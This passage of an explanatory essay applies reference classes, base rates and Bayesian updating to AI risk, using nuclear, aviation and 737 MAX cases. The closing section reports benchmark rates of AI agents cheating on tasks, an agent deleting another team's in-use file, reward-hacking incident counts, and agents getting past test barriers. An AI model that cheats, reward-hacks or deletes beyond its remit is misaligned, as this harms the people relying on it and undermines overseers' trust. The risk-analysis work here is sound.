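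- *Prior choice.* People should choose the class before they know what rate it gives. Otherwise they can reject an unwelcome rate by finding some respect in which their own case is special.

| Test | Rocket launches, for the shuttle | Earlier uses of the same AI product, for ordinary failures | Hazardous plants, for large accidents | Intelligent species, for loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
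| Shared mechanism | Yes, for booster failures | Yes | Only where AI controls a similar plant | Disputed |
| Countable exposure | Yes | Yes, if the company publishes it | Yes | No |
| Stability | Partly | Until the next version | Partly | Unknown |
| Prior choice | Yes | Easy to arrange | Possible | No, since humans stand out because they came to dominate |

The base rate for **ordinary harmful failures** can come from AI systems, but not from old accidents. A hospital that wants to know how often its sepsis tool misses a case should count the misses among its own patients. The Therac-25's accident rate is of little use for this because its uncertainty spans a factor of more than 100. Freitas-Groff's class of product defects is also a poor substitute. It combines car recalls, drug withdrawals and recalled meat, so its rates depend mostly on what counts as a defect.

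For **large accidents**, commercial nuclear power is a partly suitable reference class. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents with a melted core in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 5,000. Two of them happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years, so the rate has apparently fallen from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 11,000, though three accidents are too few to be sure. An operator that puts AI in charge of an established type of plant could reasonably start from the record of that type, but the record would not cover a flaw that made many plants fail on the same day.

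A change of units may give a class that applies more widely. Kahneman and Tversky point out that two development projects may be impossible to compare by cost but easy to compare by how far each went over budget. Benjamin and colleagues do something similar for safety, by comparing the actual risk of a new system with the risk that analysts calculated, or could have calculated, from the causes they knew about:

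| System | Actual risk as a multiple of the risk from known causes |
|---|---|
| Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, first flights | About 10 |
| Nuclear reactors, when analysts made the first full risk study | 4 to 10 |
| Space shuttle, before its 25th flight | About 5 |
| Atlas rocket, first flights | About 3 |
| Delta rocket, first flights | About 1 |

The Delta did best because its engineers had built it from an earlier rocket and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. If analysts calculate a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of disaster for a new AI-controlled plant, using only the causes they know about, someone who trusts these multiples would start from between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,000. The multiples are rough and come from a handful of programmes that Benjamin and colleagues chose partly because they had a history of accidents. But they measure how much analysts overlook when a technology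 is new, which seems more likely to apply to AI than a rocket's failure rate does.

No reference class gives a suitable base rate for loss of control over advanced AI. The species class has only one clear example, and the other classes in Freitas-Groff's survey either contain no extinctions or involve a different mechanism. Records of AI agents come closer. A developer can count how often its agents get past a barrier in tests, which gives a rate for the first step towards losing control. But that rate may change with each new model, and it does not show whether people could regain control afterwards.

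Kahneman and Tversky expected forecasters to rely on the details of the case in problems like this. A forecaster can still give a probability, but should present it as a judgment and give a range. A policymaker can then ask whether the decision would differ between the two ends of the range. If a precaution is worth its cost at both 0.1% and 10%, the policymaker can adopt it without settling which figure is right.

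## How to combine accident cases with a base rate

Where a suitable reference class exists, its rate gives a starting estimate, and particular accidents can then raise or lower it. Most people make this adjustment by feel, so nobody else can tell how far an accident moved them or whether it should have. It is safer to work in steps:

1. *State the claim* precisely enough that someone could later check it, as in "this agent will permanently destroy customer records within a year".
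2. *Choose the reference class* before looking up its rate.
3. *Take the rate*, and note the exposure behind it. One failure in 50 uses and 100 failures in 5,000 are both 2%, but one more failure would nearly double the rate in the small class and barely change it in the large one.
4. *Ask how probable the case is* if the claim is true, and then how probable it is if the claim is false. People often skip the second question.
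5. *Discount for selection and transfer.* Someone who went looking for a bad accident would probably have found one anyway, and it may involve a mechanism that the new system lacks.
6. *Update* by multiplying the odds by the discounted likelihood ratio.
7. *Test the result* by repeating the sum with other reasonable inputs.

The discount for transfer can remove most of an old accident's force. Suppose an accident is 50% probable if a claim about an AI system is true and 10% probable if it is false, provided that the AI system and the old machine work alike. The likelihood ratio is 5, which would raise an estimate of 2% to about 9%. But suppose there is only a 20% chance that they work alike. If they don't, the accident is equally probable whether the claim about AI is true or false, say 30%. The probabilities become

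if the claim is true: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 30% = 34%

if the claim is false: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%

and the ratio falls to 1.3, which raises the 2% only to 2.6%. Reassuring precedents shrink too. One with a ratio of a fifth would end up at about three quarters, and lower the 2% only to 1.5%.

### Counting an accident twice

Three core melts in about 15,000 reactor-years give a nuclear operator a base rate of 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year. Chernobyl is one of the three, and without it the rate would be 1 in 7,500, so it has already raised the estimate by half. Someone who then describes the disaster and triples the estimate, to about 1 in 1,700, has counted the same accident twice.

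The details of an accident can still help, because they may show which members of the class were in danger. If 400 reactors have an average accident rate of 1 in 5,000, and investigators trace all the danger to a fault in 40 of them, the rate for those 40 rises to 1 in 500. But the average has not changed, so an analyst who raises the estimate for the 40 has to lower it for the other 360.

Double counting is harder to spot when the starting estimate is an expert's opinion. A researcher who puts some AI risk at 5% probably already knows about the Therac-25 and Challenger accidents, and that flying became safe. Anyone who raises the 5% because of the accidents, or lowers it because of aviation, may be counting evidence the researcher already included.

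### Five cases that may amount to one

Likelihood ratios multiply only when cases are independent. That means that for someone who already knows whether the claim is true, hearing about one case would not help to predict the next. The difference can be large for a person who starts at 10%:

| Evidence | Combined ratio | The 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One case with a ratio of 2 | 2 | 18% |
| Five independent cases, each with a ratio of 2 | 32 | 78% |
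| Five retellings of one accident | 2 | 18% |
| One case with a ratio of 2, and four similar ones that each add a ratio of 1.1 | 2.9 | 25% |

A practical check is to ask how much each new case would surprise someone who has just read the others. A second overdose at Tyler, with the same machine, operator and typing correction, adds almost no support for a general claim about software. A similar failure in a chemical plant built by a different company would add more.

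*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes the related complaint that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook dependence between the events in a scenario.

Dependence between cases can also make their combined evidence stronger than multiplying their separate likelihood ratios would suggest. For example, the Therac-20 and Therac-25 support the use of hardware interlocks more strongly when compared with each other than when treated as independent cases.

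### The 737 MAX forecast

One accident was enough to support a strong forecast in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. On 29 October 2018, a new MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor indicated that the plane's nose was too high, and a program called MCAS responded by pushing the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to bring it back up. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS.

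On 7 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, ordered airlines to tell pilots how to recover. On 3 December it completed an estimate of the danger that would remain if Boeing left MCAS unchanged. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, gives the main inputs:

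- The fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and last 30 years.
- One pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS misfired.
- A crash would kill everyone aboard, plus 5 people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft.

The result was more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths.

The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) sets out the formula behind such estimates:

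risk = expected number of faults × chance that a fault leads to an accident × severity

If 1 in 100 misfires causes a crash, 15 crashes imply about 1,500 misfires. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, they would total 144,000 aircraft-years, so the rate is about one misfire per 100 aircraft-years.

A rough calculation shows how much a single accident could support. About 240 of the aircraft were in service when the first one crashed. If Boeing had delivered them steadily since May 2017, they had flown about 170 aircraft-years. With one fault in that time, the 95% confidence interval for the fault rate runs from one in 30 aircraft-years to one in 6,700. If 1 pilot in 100 failed to respond to the fault, the expected number of crashes over the fleet's life would be between 0.2 and 47.

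That range is very wide, but the FAA's guideline for passenger fleets calls for action above 0.02 expected fatal accidents, and even the lowest figure is ten times that. The estimate may be somewhat too high because the FAA made it only after a crash, and a regulator that examines designs which fail early will tend to overestimate how often they fail. Still, the case for fixing MCAS did not depend on the exact number. Investigators soon understood the mechanism, every MAX had it, and the number of aircraft was known. Evidence from one MAX almost certainly applied to the others, but we can't be as confident that it applies to an AI agent.

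The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. According to FlightGlobal, the agency's administrator said the analysis was meant to help decide how quickly to require one. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after MCAS misfired again, killing all 157 people aboard. The FAA completed a new analysis on 12 March and grounded the fleet the next day.

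The forecast made a second crash so soon unlikely, so the crash did not confirm it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes the forecast as one fatal crash every two years, but that average is for a fleet of thousands. Between 3 December and 10 March, the few hundred aircraft in service flew only about 90 aircraft-years. On the FAA's inputs, the chance of a crash in that time was about 1%, or nearer 2% if the fleet is assumed to average only half its full size over the 30 years.

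The second crash is therefore evidence that the inputs were too optimistic. If half of all pilots had failed to respond, instead of 1 in 100, the chance of a crash by 10 March would have been about 37%. The crash favours the higher failure rate by about 40 to 1. But it doesn't show that pilots were the problem, because more frequent sensor faults would also have made a crash more likely.

Boeing had some earlier evidence about pilots from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS misfire in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the result. If this was the only trial, a failure is 50 times as probable if half of pilots fail as it is if 1 in 100 do. If Boeing ran 20 trials, the chance of at least one failure is 18%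 even at the lower rate, so seeing one is only about 5.5 times as probable at the higher rate.

The FAA most needed the last step, testing other assumptions. The National Academies found that the agency's guidance compares a single best estimate with the thresholds and does not allow for uncertainty. If deliveries continued at the same pace, the chance of another crash before July was about 2% with 1 pilot in 100 failing and about 70% with half of pilots failing. According to The Columbian, the FAA would not share the data behind its 2018 conclusions with the National Academies' reviewers, which makes the choice of 1 in 100 hard to check.

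People remember this forecast because a second crash followed it, so it gives no idea how often such forecasts are right.

The two crashes count as two cases if the claim is that MCAS was dangerous, since each was a separate result of the same faulty design. But they are much closer to one case as evidence that commercial pressure leads companies to sell unsafe machines, since both followed from the same decisions at Boeing.

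### Near misses as fractions of an accident

The FAA could make its forecast only after a crash, whereas nuclear regulators try to learn from events that stop short of an accident. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used *precursor analysis*, which estimates the probability that a near miss would have gone on to damage the reactor core, given what had already failed.

Analysts start from a model of the plant's safeguards. They mark everything that failed in the event as failed, and give everything else its usual chance of failing, even if it worked during the event. The commission treats an event as a precursor if the resulting probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

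Operators at Davis-Besse found a stuck valve in time. If we assume, for illustration, that operators in their position would miss it 1 time in 10, and that the remaining safeguards would then fail 1 time in 20, the event counts as 1/200 of an accident.

Adding up such fractions gives a rate even where no accident has happened. If a group of 100 reactors had that event and ten others in one year, and each of the ten had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an accident, the total would be 0.006 accidents, or about one per 17,000 reactor-years. A year without an accident at 100 reactors would, by itself, show only that the rate was probably below 3% per reactor-year.

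Before Air France 447, this method could have helped airlines judge how close crews came to an accident when speed probes iced over. But the result depends on how the analyst models the safeguards. An analyst who overlooks a cause that could disable several safeguards at once will underestimate how dangerous the near misses were.

### Letting related classes inform each other

An analyst with several plausible reference classes does not have to pick one and ignore the rest. *Partial pooling* starts from each class's own record and moves its estimate towards the average for related classes. It moves the estimate further when the class has little exposure or when the classes are very similar. A simple version is

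estimate = (failures + k × average rate) / (exposure + k)

where k is the amount of exposure that the related classes are worth.

For example, imagine that companies whose AI agents can edit customer records suffer a permanent loss of data in 2% of company-years, averaged over all kinds of agent. One new kind has caused one loss in 20 company-years, or 5%. The best estimate for the new kind depends on how much it resembles the others:

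| Similarity to other agents | k, in company-years | Estimate for the new kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| Loose | 20 | 3.5% |
| Fairly close | 100 | 2.5% |
| Nearly identical | 1,000 | 2.1% |

Analysts can calculate k when they have good records for several classes of agent. If the true rates for these classes typically differ from the 2% average by 1.4 percentage points, k is about 100. But no such records show how far the rates for AI agents differ from those for radiation machines or airliners, so an analyst who wants to pool AI with older machines has to guess k, which raises the same problem as the chance of transfer.

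### An AI agent from start to finish

One of these companies might use the whole procedure to make the following decision. The figures are again invented. The company's agent has edited records for a year without a loss, and an employee approves every deletion. A manager wants to drop the approvals, but a colleague objects that this is how AECL came to build the Therac-25 without hardware interlocks.

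They first agree on the claim to assess, which is that without approvals the agent will permanently destroy customer records within a year. Their reference class is companies that use similar agents and do require approval. The pooled estimate for that class is 2.5% a year. Their own clean year hardly changes that estimate, because a clean year was 97.5% probable at that rate.

The Therac-25 is not in the reference class, so citing it does not count any evidence twice. It has no direct bearing on this agent, but it is evidence about whether removing an independent safeguard generally makes hidden faults much more dangerous. The colleague starts with even odds that this is true of older machines. The colleague thinks a machine without the safeguard has a 60% chance of a record as bad as the Therac-25's if it is true and a 10% chance if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 6.

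But nobody picked the Therac-25 at random. Suppose someone looked at four such machines and reported only the worst one. The chance of finding at least one bad record among the four is 97% if the mechanism is real and 34% if it is not. The likelihood ratio falls to 2.8, and the probability that the mechanism is real is 74% instead of the 86% implied by the undiscounted ratio.

The two of them give the mechanism a 50% chance of transferring to their agent, because the company keeps backups that might do the job of an interlock. If it does transfer, they put the risk without approvals at 10% a year. The transfer model then gives

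2.5% + 0.74 × 0.5 × (10% − 2.5%) = 5.3%

They repeat the sum with other inputs that they find reasonable:

| Inputs | Risk with approvals | Mechanism is real | It transfers | Risk if it transfers | Risk without approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 50% | 20% | 5% | 1.4% |
| Middle | 2.5% | 74% | 50% | 10% | 5.3% |
| High | 5% | 90% | 80% | 20% | 15.8% |

If a permanent loss would cost $2 million, dropping the approvals adds an expected cost of $8,000 a year with the low inputs, $56,000 with the middle ones and $216,000 with the high ones. The approvals take $20,000 of staff time, so the manager is right with the low inputs and the colleague is right with the others.

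Finding another accident as informative as the Therac-25 case, and independent of it, would raise the middle estimate from 5.3% to 5.8%. It would be more useful to run the agent without approvals on a copy of the records and check whether the backups can undo every deletion. If the test lowered the chance of transfer to 5%, the estimate would fall to 2.8%, and the manager could drop the approvals. If it raised the chance to 95%, the estimate would rise to 7.8%.

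### When measurement replaces analogy

Testers now publish results of this kind for many models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent assigned to free space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

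Some of the rates come from the tracker itself and others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
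| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A buyer could not have learned this from any set of old accidents. The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and even Google's models differ by a factor of about eight. When rates vary this much, partial pooling helps little. For instance, if models averaged 20% and typically differed from that by 20 percentage points, k would be only 3 runs, so a few dozen independent runs of a new model would outweigh all the data on the others.

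According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and repeated runs of one scenario are not independent tests of a model's general honesty. A model could score 0.8% by cheating rarely in every scenario, or by cheating in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. These two patterns would call for different precautions.

Testers also miss some cheating. AISI uses a language model to search for cheating in its own evaluations and treats its figures as lower bounds. NIST, the American standards agency, presents its counts as what its review tool detected, not as absolute claims about any model. The choice of tasks also affects the figures. The Decoder reports that every frontier model in AISI's cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat.

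Estimating the probability of a catastrophe requires much more than the cheating rate. Touzet and colleagues point out that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output, and the same is true of cheating rates. The risk model must also describe how a cheat could lead to a disaster, how often the opportunity arises in real use, and how likely each safeguard is to fail.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents in which people said AI agents had misbehaved, and its language-model classifier rated 3.4% of them severe. This does not fill the gap, because multiplying 0.8% by 3.4% would not give the chance that a run of GPT-6.2 Astra does severe harm. The reports are unverified and cover many models, and only 6% of them involve reward hacking. Reporting bias towards serious incidents probably inflates the severe share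 too.

It is also unclear how cheating on small tasks relates to behaviour when more is at stake. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a warning sign. InternetUA mentions some evidence for this view, from Anthropic research in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. The view still assumes that behaviour transfers from one setting to another within the same model, but developers can test this directly. According to The Decoder, AISI adds that the consequences could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because more capable models may cheat in ways that are more harmful and harder to detect.

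An invented example shows how much the missing steps matter. Suppose people run an agent a billion times a year and it cheats in 0.8% of runs, or 8 million times. If one cheat in a trillion leads to a catastrophe, the annual risk is 0.0008%. If one in 100 million does, the risk is about 8%, 10,000 times as high. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may give only a very broad range. In this example, measuring the 0.8% more precisely would barely narrow the range.
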